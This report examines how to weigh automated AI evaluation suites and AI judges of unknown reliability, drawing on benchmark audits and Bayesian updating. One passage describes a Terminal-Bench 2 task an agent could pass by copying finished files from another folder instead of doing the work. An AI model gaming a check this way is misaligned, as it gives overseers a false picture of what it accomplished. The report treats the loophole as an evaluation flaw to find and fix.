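# Choosing among automated AI evaluation suites when their reliability is unknown

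## What it means to trust an automated evaluator

Automated evaluation means testing AI models with software that grades their answers. Developers use it to track progress and advertise new models, and buyers use it to choose between products. Regulators have begun to rely on it too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) that such tests will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risks under the EU's AI Act.

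There are many automated tests of AI models, and they often disagree. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes model rankings that shift substantially even between closely related tasks, such as two sets of mathematics problems. Anyone choosing a model must therefore also decide which tests to believe, usually without knowing how good any of them is.

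### Three evaluators and two models

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to write letters explaining its claim decisions. It has two candidates, X and Y, and three automatic ways of comparing them.

- A is a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on insurance rules. A program checks each chosen option against an answer key. X scores higher.
- B is another AI model, which reads X's letter and Y's letter about the same claim and picks the better one. X wins most of the pairs.
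- C is a set of 150 past claims, each with a list of facts that the letter must state. A program searches each letter for them. Y scores higher.

That makes two against one for X, and nobody at the company knows which evaluator is right.

A and C are *evaluation suites*, fixed sets of test items, each with an automatic rule for scoring a model's answers. A *benchmark* is a published suite. B is a *judge*, an AI model that scores or compares other models' outputs. An *evaluator* is anything that scores models automatically, and the *pool* is the set of evaluators to choose from, here A, B and C.

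A suite follows a fixed routine in which software sends each item to the model, picks the answer out of the reply, applies the scoring rule and averages the results. A judge is given a prompt containing the question, the answer or pair of answers, and often a rubric, which is a written account of what each grade requires. The judge writes back a grade or a preference, and software reads it, though this step can fail. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short answers, and the software could read a full set of verdicts for only 180. A suite whose questions have no single right answer may also use a judge as its scoring rule.

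The company lacks a *verified outcome*, which is the result it cares about, established by a more trusted and more costly check. Experienced claims staff could read both models' letters on 500 new claims, without knowing which model wrote which, and say whose letters they would rather send. At ten minutes a letter, this would take nearly 170 hours of skilled work, and staff would have to repeat it for the next model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about its draft guidance of January 2026, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, which are also the organisations least able to check those benchmarks.

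Some outcomes are hard to verify even with a large budget. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that researchers are running out of ways to test models whose abilities exceed those of the people grading them. Experts also don't always agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people graded models' legal reasoning on human rights cases. All three ranked the experimental settings in the same order, but agreement between their comprehensiveness scores was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A verified outcome is a better check than the evaluator, but it can still be wrong.

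### Consistency, accuracy and validity

The title of this report uses "reliability" in its everyday sense, which covers consistency, accuracy and validity. *Consistency*, which measurement theory calls reliability, is the extent to which an evaluator gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the evaluator's verdict matches the verified outcome. *Validity* is how well a score measures the quality people take it to measure.

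An evaluator can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. ReXVQA is a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, meant to test whether models can read the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that cannot process images, trained it on the benchmark's public practice questions with the X-rays removed, and ran it on the held-out test. It beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, by picking up cues in the wording and structure of the questions. Scoring its answers again with the same key would give the same result every time. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not enough to show that a model can read X-rays, though the experiment does not prove that other models ignore the images they receive.

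An automated judge's measured consistency depends on what changes between repeated ratings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated 7,200 ratings by AI judges of short texts by language learners. When the same judge rated the same texts again under the same prompt, agreement between runs was about .93. When repetitions could also use a different but equally acceptable prompt or judge model, the comparable figure for a single rating was .74. Kishore chose the sizes of the errors, so these numbers do not describe any real judge. The problem still applies to real judges, because rerunning a judge under the same prompt does not reveal a mistake it makes every time.

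Real judges show the same gap. In the study of legal reasoning, three AI judges agreed with one another far more than the three people did (0.41 against 0.09 on comprehensiveness), yet each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. Part of that weakness must come from the human scores, since an average of three people who barely agree is noisy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, avoided some of this difficulty by editing the answers themselves. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged and change it when the edit does. Judges that did well on the first requirement scored 0.945 out of 1 on it, but 0.319 on the second.

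Accuracy comes closer to what the company wants, but it depends on what counts as a case. B might pick the better letter in most pairs and still pick the wrong model if its mistakes all favour one model. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over 500 letters, but a bias towards X's style does not. For choosing models, the relevant case is a whole comparison between two models, and few of those have been verified. If the company has verified four and C was right in three, that is weak evidence, because a fair coin would do at least as well 5 times in 16.

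*Trust* is the probability or weight that a decision maker gives to an evaluator's verdict. It differs from the evaluator's accuracy, which is usually unknown, so the decision maker has to estimate how much to rely on the verdict. When the evaluator has only a short record, much of that estimate has to come from the *prior*, the probability distribution over the evaluator's accuracy that the decision maker holds before seeing that record.

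A good record can also hide poor validity. Kishore made the simulated judges give longer texts a bonus that the simulated human raters did not give. The judges' combined scores still correlated at .88 with the human average and met the usual standards for agreement, because longer texts in that data were somewhat better. If B had the same flaw and had so far compared only models whose better letters were also longer, its accuracy would look excellent until it had to judge a model like Y that wrote good, short letters.

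Many measurement theorists treat validity as a property of a particular use of a score, not of the test. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this view to AI, arguing that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, which someone has to state and defend. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the usual chain of steps, from performance to a score, from the score on these items to similar items, from there to the real task, and then to a decision.

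The chain of inference for evaluator A goes from ticked options to a mark, from a mark on 1,000 questions to knowledge of insurance rules in general, from knowing the rules to writing a clear letter, and from there to adopting X. The step from rules to letters looks weakest, but the step from these questions to similar ones can also fail. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes a model's score on a benchmark's own questions from the score it would get across the population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the first score but not the second.

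Labels are a poor guide to what a suite measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. One of the benchmarks, BBQ-accuracy, is supposed to measure social bias, and it is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. Its ranking of models resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. Bias tests could disagree with each other because "bias" covers several different things, but that doesn't easily explain why BBQ-accuracy's ranking was closer to those of reasoning tests.

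### Three uses of an evaluator

The company might want C to provide an absolute score ("Y's letters state 88% of the required facts"), a ranking ("Y does better than X"), or a pass-or-fail decision against a threshold ("Y states at least 85%, so we can use it"). An evaluator can be good enough for one of these purposes but not another, because different errors matter for each.

Kishore's simulation makes this exact for rankings and absolute scores. Let S be the real variation in quality among the texts, R the variation from errors that change their order, and H the variation from overall harshness or generosity, which moves every score up or down together. For a single rating:

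- dependability of a ranking = S / (S + R) = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) ≈ .74
- dependability of an absolute score = S / (S + R + H) = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386 + 0.139) ≈ .67

A harsh judge does not distort a ranking if it is equally harsh to everyone. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) cites supporting evidence from a study of 4,315 real essays, in which AI raters were adequate for ranking the essays but less reliable for judging them against a fixed standard.

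Older benchmarks fit this pattern too. Hardt observes that rankings of image-recognition models carried over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but their absolute scores did not. He doubts that rankings of language models are as stable. Developers train these models on huge scrapes of the internet, and a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. The extreme case is *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. If X's training data included A's questions, A's ranking is as suspect as its scores.

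Rankings also tend to be least reliable among models with similar scores, where buyers need them most. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) examined HELM, a benchmark that combines 16 groups of tasks, using the scores of 37 models. They repeatedly resampled the test questions at random and checked which conclusions stayed the same. The overall ranking and the models' scores held up well, but the identity of the best model did not, and adjacent models often swapped places even with the full number of questions. HELM could distinguish strong models from middling ones, but that is little help to a company choosing between X and Y when both are near the top.

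A judge that ranks answers roughly correctly can still make errors at a pass mark, as Zhu's experiment shows. Zhu wrote the short answers to specification, so the correct mark on each ten-point checklist was known in advance. The judge's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, so it put the answers in roughly the right order. But it gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and denied credit for only 0.1% of those that were present, so its totals were about half a point too high on average. Its pass-or-fail verdicts were right for 96% of the answers with a pass mark of four and for 90% with a pass mark of six. This was one judge on artificial answers, and other judges may err in other directions, but a company that used this one to screen letters would let through more bad ones than it realised.

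The opposite mismatch is also common. A suite is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. MNIST, a classic test of reading handwritten digits, is saturated, with current methods scoring about 99.87%. A suite on which X scores 98.1% and Y scores 98.3% may be good for confirming that both meet a 90% threshold, but it is nearly useless for choosing between them.

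### Choosing one evaluator or weighting several

The company can follow one evaluator or combine all three. Suppose it gives A, B and C weights that add up to one and adopts the model with more total weight behind it. X, which A and B rate higher, then wins whenever C's weight is below one half, as it is when the weights are equal. But if C is right nine times in ten and A and B are right only slightly more than half the time, following C alone is better. And if A and B share a flaw, their two verdicts may provide little more evidence than one.

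When models score closely, the choice and weighting of benchmarks can determine which one ranks first. *BenchScope* (2026) tested 10,000 random sets of weights for six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. Many of those weightings are more lopsided than anyone would reasonably choose, so the 38% figure probably overstates the practical risk. A simpler test is to drop MMLU-Pro, which ranked the models almost the same way as another of the six benchmarks. The overall order barely changed, but the top model fell to fourth.

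Mathematical rules can adjust such weights as verified outcomes arrive. Theorists usually judge these rules by their *regret*, which is the chooser's loss minus the loss of the single evaluator in the pool that turned out to be best. Low regret is useful only if two assumptions hold.

One assumption is *stationarity*, that an evaluator's accuracy stays the same over time and across the models under test. Kishore warns that companies update their models without notice, so if B runs on a rented model, it may have changed between comparing last year's candidates and comparing X and Y. A suite can also lose accuracy even if its items stay the same, once its questions leak into training data or the models become too capable for it.

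The other assumption is that the pool is fixed and contains at least one good member. If A tests the wrong skill, B rewards length and C rewards lists of facts that no customer can follow, the company can do as well as the best of them, which means zero regret in the technical sense, and still send out bad letters.

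## How often benchmarks fail when they are reviewed or audited

A company choosing among evaluators would like to know how common bad ones are, but there is no good count of how often benchmarks favour the wrong model. The nearest evidence comes from reviews of how researchers built their benchmarks and from audits for mistakes in the questions and answer keys.

### How researchers build benchmarks

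*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out off-topic papers, such as those about speed or energy use, which left 522. Twenty-nine specialists read these and kept the 445 that presented a new benchmark or a substantially changed one.

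For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring rule and the paper's claims. A second person repeated the review for 46 randomly chosen papers. Agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate (.524), so differences of a few points between the resulting percentages mean little.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without them, readers can't tell whether one model's lead is real or due to chance. Suppose one model answers 73% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 70%. If the two were equally good and their mistakes were unrelated, a gap at least that large would occur nearly 30% of the time.

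About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested, so about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Some evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4% of the papers. The standard for evidence was low, and a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better was enough to meet it.

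Questions were often chosen for convenience too, and 12.3% of the papers relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

None of these weaknesses proves that a score is wrong. A benchmark without error bars will still rank the better model first if that model is far ahead. Bean and colleagues did not compare benchmark results with verified outcomes, so the 16% figure does not measure how many benchmarks are reliable. Their review also leaves out suites that AI companies release without peer review, which may include many of the ones buyers see most often.

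A benchmark can follow good practice and still contain faulty questions, which someone has to find by checking the questions themselves. Bean and colleagues used GSM8K, a popular set of school-level arithmetic problems, as a worked example and judged it generally valid for its purpose, with a clear definition, a large sample and repeated runs. But *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier audit that labelled 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as ambiguous or having the wrong answer in the key.

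### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Software checks each model's final answer. Experts reviewed every problem before it went in. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. They compared this to the error rates of other major benchmarks, but Epoch AI's later figures were very different.

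| Date | What the figure covers | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Errors that second reviewers found in a random subsample | about 5% |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's original estimate, as it restated it | 7% |
| October 2025 | Known errors still awaiting correction | 2% |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's "conservative" allowance for errors | 10% |
| May 2026 | Problems that an AI-assisted review flagged as having fatal errors | about a third |
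| June 2026 | Problems whose errors Epoch AI addressed in version 2 | 42% |

When Epoch AI announced the May figure on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it said it believed most of the flags were right and promised a thorough human review. Version 2 followed on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones in its changelog, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). The May figure covers only fatal errors, so part of the increase may come from less serious ones.

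The early estimate may have been low partly because of what Epoch AI counted as an error. According to *FrontierMath*, a reference article on systems-analysis.ru, the second reviewers checked 35 problems and found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. Two in 35 is close to the published 1 in 20. Counting every defect would have given up to ten in 35, or 29%, which is not far from what the AI-assisted review flagged. Chance is a weaker explanation, because two wrong answers in 35 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, but hardly with 42%. The early sample also came from a much smaller collection, and the problems Epoch AI added later may have been worse.

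A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and some take days, so a reviewer who didn't redo the whole solution could easily miss a mistake. The 2% figure was low because it included only errors that someone had already noticed.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled 127 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in the main part of the benchmark. At least one run had solved 165 of them, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that more runs would not raise this above 70%, allowed for an estimated 10% of problems being faulty, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. Version 2 of the benchmark corrected or removed 43% of the problems in this part, so some that looked too hard may have had wrong answer keys.

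A benchmark's results can still be open to doubt after its errors are corrected. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could give its models an advantage even if its answer key is correct.

### Why scores can change while rankings hold

Scores rose with version 2 of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), its newsletter for 12 June, describes a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities and puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top. But correcting a test can raise scores even if no model has improved. Separating the two effects requires scoring the same models on both versions, and Epoch AI did rescore a selection of earlier models. Their scores went up and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts. Models with neighbouring ranks could still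 have swapped places.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose 40% of a suite's problems have wrong answer keys, so that no model gets credit for them, and that these problems are otherwise as hard as the rest. Model P can solve 60% of the problems and model Q can solve 50%. Their reported scores are:

- P: 0.6 × 60% = 36%
- Q: 0.6 × 50% = 30%

Correcting the answer keys raises both scores by two-thirds and leaves P ahead. A company using the original scores to find the better model would have chosen correctly, but one that needed a model able to solve half of such problems would have wrongly rejected both. The faulty keys also cut P's lead from ten points to six, which makes the order more likely to reverse by chance.

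A benchmark's ranking of models is less reliable when a fault affects some models more than others. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a fault in the grading software for one of the 48 private problems in the hardest part of the benchmark. When Epoch AI regraded the old answers in January 2026, it found that five models had solved the problem, all of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. One problem was worth about two percentage points, enough to change the order of models with nearly equal scores.

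### Finding faulty questions from models' answers

Checking thousands of questions by hand takes a lot of work, so Truong and colleagues narrow down which ones to check by looking for odd patterns in answers that models have already given. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.

Developers usually report a model's average score, as if that one number captured everything the suite reveals about its ability. Truong and colleagues show that this assumption, together with the standard one that a model's answers to different questions are independent once its ability is fixed, leads to a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model:

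P(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. Greater ability raises the chance of a right answer on every question. So models that get one question right should tend to do better on the others, and apart from noise, no two questions should be negatively correlated. If weak models get a question right and strong models get it wrong, the question should be checked. Its answer key may be wrong, or the strong models may have detected an ambiguity.

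Truong and colleagues applied this to nine well-known benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models. For each benchmark, they ranked the questions by their average correlation with all the others. Reviewers, mostly specialists in the subject, then checked the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. One question in a Thai exam was unanswerable because scanning software had misread the numeral seven as three. Some medical questions referred to missing pictures.

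The 84% measures how well the method directs reviewers' time, not the share of bad questions in a benchmark. In a suite of 1,000 questions, 42 confirmed faults would show only that at least 4.2% of the questions are faulty. The method can also flag a sound question because it tests a different skill from the rest. And it cannot detect a wrong answer key on a question that every model fails, because identical scores have no correlation with scores on other questions. On a benchmark as hard as FrontierMath once was, every model would have failed many of the questions with wrong keys.

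The fault rate also depends heavily on what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues cite a figure of about 5% for GSM8K, but the audit labels they use, which cover only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, give a rate of nearly 9%. When they checked the first 100 questions and included grading mistakes, about 30 were faulty, 28 of them because of grading mistakes. The software marked "$7.00" wrong when the key was "$7". Running the same questions with better grading software would avoid most of these faults.

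Faulty questions can overturn a ranking even when they are fairly rare. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on the original GSM8K to second from the top on the revised version. The best models answer nearly all of GSM8K's sound questions correctly, so the faulty ones can decide their order.

Faulty questions can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. Suppose 90 of a suite's 1,000 questions are faulty. One model answers 98% of the 910 sound questions correctly and happens to get credit for 20 of the faulty ones, for a total of about 912 points. Another answers only 96% of the sound questions correctly but gets credit for 50 faulty ones, for a total of about 924.

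FrontierMath's rankings apparently held up even though its fault rate was more than four times as high as GSM8K's. A buyer therefore can't tell from the share of faulty questions alone whether a ranking is reliable.

### Why audit rates are hard to generalise

Auditors tend to choose benchmarks that are famous, that already look suspicious, or that have data they can get. Truong and colleagues' method, for example, works best with answers from at least 60 to 80 models, which few obscure benchmarks have. Famous suites might have fewer faults because their developers spent more on them, or more known faults because more people have looked. It isn't clear which way this selection biases the published rates.

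Auditors often start with the questions that models fail, as OpenAI did with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, instead of picking questions at random. This is an efficient way to find faults, but it exaggerates how common they are. Suppose models fail 100 of a suite's 500 questions, and auditors find that 60 of those 100 are faulty. The rate among the audited questions is 60%, but the audit has found faults in only 12% of the suite.

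An audit of failures also misses questions that are too easy to pass. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes one in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. The agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. The automatic tests check only the contents of the final files, so an agent could pass by copying finished versions from another folder.

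Gabor found this by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate how thoroughly each task's tests checked the work. Claude rated 15 tasks low. Gabor considered two of them sound and lacked the expertise to judge three more, which leaves ten tasks with confirmed faults. The benchmark's developers had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task. Gabor does not give the total number of tasks, so the fault rate can't be calculated from this count alone.

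An error rate for one part of a suite may not apply to the rest. Gabor cites researchers at the laboratory FutureHouse who concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-written questions, were probably wrong. This finding is a good reason to distrust the exam's chemistry and biology scores, but weak evidence about its mathematics questions.

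Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article about a paper by Truong and colleagues, reports that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, but the paper's 5% refers to questions in GSM8K, not to whole benchmarks. The same overall share of faulty questions can affect the choice of a suite differently, depending on how the faults are spread. If twenty suites of equal size each have 5% faulty questions, all of them may still rank the better model first when the gap between models is wide. If nineteen are perfect and one is entirely faulty, a company that picks one at random has a 1 in 20 chance of learning nothing.

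The insurance company can get a more useful figure by auditing its own suite. If its staff checked a random 50 of the 1,000 questions in A and found five faulty, the true rate would probably lie between about 3% and 22%. They would still miss some faults, as FrontierMath's reviewers did. For each fault they found, they should also check whether it helped X or Y.

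## Setting a prior and updating it from verified outcomes

The insurance company can estimate how often each evaluator picks the better model by comparing its verdicts on earlier cases with verified outcomes. Auditing a suite's questions does not show this. Suppose the company and other insurers collect 20 earlier comparisons between pairs of models, in which claims staff established which model wrote the better letters. The insurers run A, the multiple-choice suite, and B, the AI judge, on the same pairs. A picks the better model in 14 of the 20 comparisons and B in 17.

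B has the better record, but 20 cases is a small sample. The company also already had some reason to prefer A, because several suites much like it have done well at other firms, while B is new. Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining this background knowledge with the record.

### The Beta prior and its update

Let q be an evaluator's accuracy. The company doesn't know q, so it describes its uncertainty with a prior. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b:

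density of q ∝ q^(a−1) × (1−q)^(b−1)

One can read a as imagined past successes and b as imagined past failures. The mean of the distribution is a/(a+b). The sum a+b is the *strength* of the prior, and a stronger prior takes more evidence to move the mean. The company gives A the prior Beta(8,2), as if it had seen A get 8 cases out of 10 right. It gives B the prior Beta(2,2), which has a mean of 0.5 and a strength of only 4.

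Each time an evaluator gets a verified case right, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by q, the probability of a right verdict. Each wrong verdict multiplies it by 1−q. After s right verdicts and f wrong ones, the density is proportional to:

q^(a−1) × (1−q)^(b−1) × q^s × (1−q)^f = q^(a+s−1) × (1−q)^(b+f−1)

This is another Beta distribution, with parameters a+s and b+f. The company therefore only has to add the real successes and failures to the imagined ones:

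- A: Beta(8+14, 2+6) = Beta(22,8), with a mean of 22/30 ≈ 0.73
- B: Beta(2+17, 2+3) = Beta(19,5), with a mean of 19/24 ≈ 0.79

B is now ahead, but the probability that it is the more accurate of the two is only about 70%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies the same update to the models under test, with a separate Beta distribution for each prompt.

The updated mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of right verdicts. With n verified cases, the prior gets a weight of (a+b)/(a+b+n), which is one third for A and one sixth for B. Had the company been more firmly sceptical of B, the order could have been different:

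| Prior for B | Strength | B's mean after 17 right out of 20 | Ahead, with A at 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 2 | 0.82 | B |
| Beta(2,2) | 4 | 0.79 | B |
| Beta(5,5) | 10 | 0.73 | Tie |
| Beta(10,10) | 20 | 0.68 | A |

The strength of A's prior matters much less here because its mean of 0.8 is close to B's result. Even Beta(80,20) would bring A only to 0.78. With enough data, B's prior stops mattering too. If both evaluators kept the same success rates over 200 cases, B would lead by 0.82 to 0.70 even from Beta(10,10).

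### Learning the prior from similar evaluators

If the company has records for similar evaluators, it can use them to estimate a prior instead of guessing one. Suppose other firms have checked eight multiple-choice suites on 50 cases each. On average the suites were right 75% of the time, with a standard deviation between suites of 10 percentage points. If all eight had the same accuracy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, so some of the differences are probably real. A Beta prior with mean 0.75 and strength 28, which is Beta(21,7), would produce about the observed spread.

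A new suite from this family that gets 12 of 20 cases right would have an estimated accuracy of (21+12)/(28+20) ≈ 0.69, compared with 0.60 from its own record alone. If the eight suites had differed more, the prior would be weaker and the new suite's record would affect the estimate more.

Eight suites give only a rough estimate of the prior's mean and strength. A full *hierarchical model* accounts for this uncertainty by giving the mean and strength their own priors and estimating them together with each evaluator's accuracy. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) sets up such a model for the reliability of language models in different subject areas.

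This kind of sharing has worked well in related problems. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) compared pairs of classifiers on many datasets and got smaller errors by analysing the datasets jointly than by averaging each dataset's results separately. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps AI agents were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a common resampling method.

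Evaluators can share a prior if they are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing their records the company has no reason to expect one to be more accurate than another. Two multiple-choice suites on insurance rules might qualify, but a multiple-choice suite and an AI judge probably don't, because they fail for different reasons. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem by grouping graders by type. In its simulated example, each human grader's leniency comes from one distribution and each AI grader's from another, so when a grader has few ratings, the only other graders that inform its estimate are those of the same type.

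A shared prior can give a poor estimate for a suite that is unlike the rest of its family. If a suite with a true accuracy of 0.95 gets 19 of 20 cases right, starting from Beta(21,7) gives an estimated accuracy of only 0.83. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in Meta's online experiments by letting the pull towards the average differ from one experiment to the next.

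### Choosing a prior when there is no family

B has no family with a usable record. Published audit rates are a poor substitute because they measure how many questions are faulty, not how often rankings are wrong. The company could ask AI models to suggest a prior, but asking several may not help much. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) examines such priors for small regression problems and shows that no pooling method can remove a bias that all the models share.

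One option is the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Including accuracies below 0.5 is reasonable because a strongly biased judge can be wrong more than half the time. Another option is a sceptical prior such as Beta(10,10), which is concentrated around 0.5, so it takes a long record to move the estimate far. But this prior keeps pulling a good evaluator's estimate down toward 0.5 long after the record has made the original suspicion implausible.

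A mixture avoids this by treating "this evaluator is uninformative" as a separate possibility. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that B is no better than a coin, and otherwise uses the uniform prior. The record then shifts probability toward the possibility under which it was more likely. A coin gets exactly 17 of 20 cases right about 0.1% of the time, while the uniform prior gives that result a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%, so a record of 17 right almost rules out the coin.

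| Record | Mean, uniform prior | Mean, Beta(10,10) | Mean, mixture | Chance that B is a coin, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 52% |
| 14 of 20 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 17 of 20 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 1% |

The mixture is about as cautious as the sceptical prior when the record is weak, and gives nearly the same answer as the uniform prior when the record is strong. The 30% is still a judgement, but it is easier to discuss than the strength of a Beta distribution.

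### Why the best record is usually too good

Suppose the company tests ten evaluators on 40 verified cases each, and all ten have a true accuracy of 0.75. Their measured accuracies will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.068. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top evaluator will score about 0.75 + 1.54 × 0.068 ≈ 0.85. If the company picks that evaluator, its accuracy on new cases will still average 0.75.

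Decision theorists call the tendency to overestimate the chosen option the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated a choice among three options with equally spaced true values, measured in standard deviations of the measurement error. When all three options were equally good, the chosen option was overestimated by 0.85 on average. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring options, the chooser picked the best one 73% of the time and still overestimated the chosen option by 0.54 on average. For evaluators tested on 40 cases each, that gap is about 7 percentage points of accuracy, and the overestimate is nearly 4 points.

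Shrinkage towards the prior reduces the overestimate. Starting from Beta(21,7), an evaluator that gets 34 of 40 cases right has an estimated accuracy of 55/68 ≈ 0.81. That is still too high, because the prior allows for real differences between evaluators, and the evaluators in this example are equally accurate. Fitting a hierarchical model to the ten records would usually show little more variation than chance produces, and so give a much stronger prior. With a prior strength of 400, the estimate would be 0.76.

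How much to shrink depends on how much of the variation is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep whichever scores best. Leaving aside any error that all the candidates share, the winner's expected overstatement is:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum for that number of candidates (1.54 for ten). With ten equally accurate evaluators, h² is zero and the overstatement is the full 10 points. If the ten came from the Beta(21,7) family instead, h² would be 40/(40+28) ≈ 0.59, σ would be about 0.105, and the overstatement would be nearly 7 points. The Bayesian update weights the record by the same 0.59, so if the prior is right, it removes the luck and keeps the real difference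 on average.

Shrinkage doesn't change which evaluator ranks first if all of them have the same prior and the same number of cases. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the estimate of what decisions will achieve is too optimistic, even though the decisions aren't bad. When the number of cases differs, shrinkage can also change the choice. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 cases looks better than one that is right on 160 of 200. But with a Beta(21,7) prior, their estimated accuracies are 0.789 and 0.794, so the second is slightly ahead.

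The same effect inflates the scores of models at the top of leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the leaders' scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The estimate for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 0.90 points. The top score there rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

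Xu and colleagues correct the winning model's score without a prior. They repeatedly draw a smaller random set of the benchmark's tasks, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then rescale this gap for the smaller number of tasks to get the correction. When they ranked models on half of the tasks and checked the scores on the other half, the correction cut the top model's average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method suits a leaderboard with hundreds of tasks, but it can't use outside knowledge, which is much of what the company has when it judges an evaluator on 20 cases.

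### Choosing an evaluator and deciding when to stop checking

The Bayesian decision rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that adopting the worse model costs the company $100,000, whichever model that is. Following A has an expected loss of about $26,700 (0.267 × $100,000), and following B has an expected loss of about $20,800. The company should use B unless running it costs at least $5,800 more per comparison than running A.

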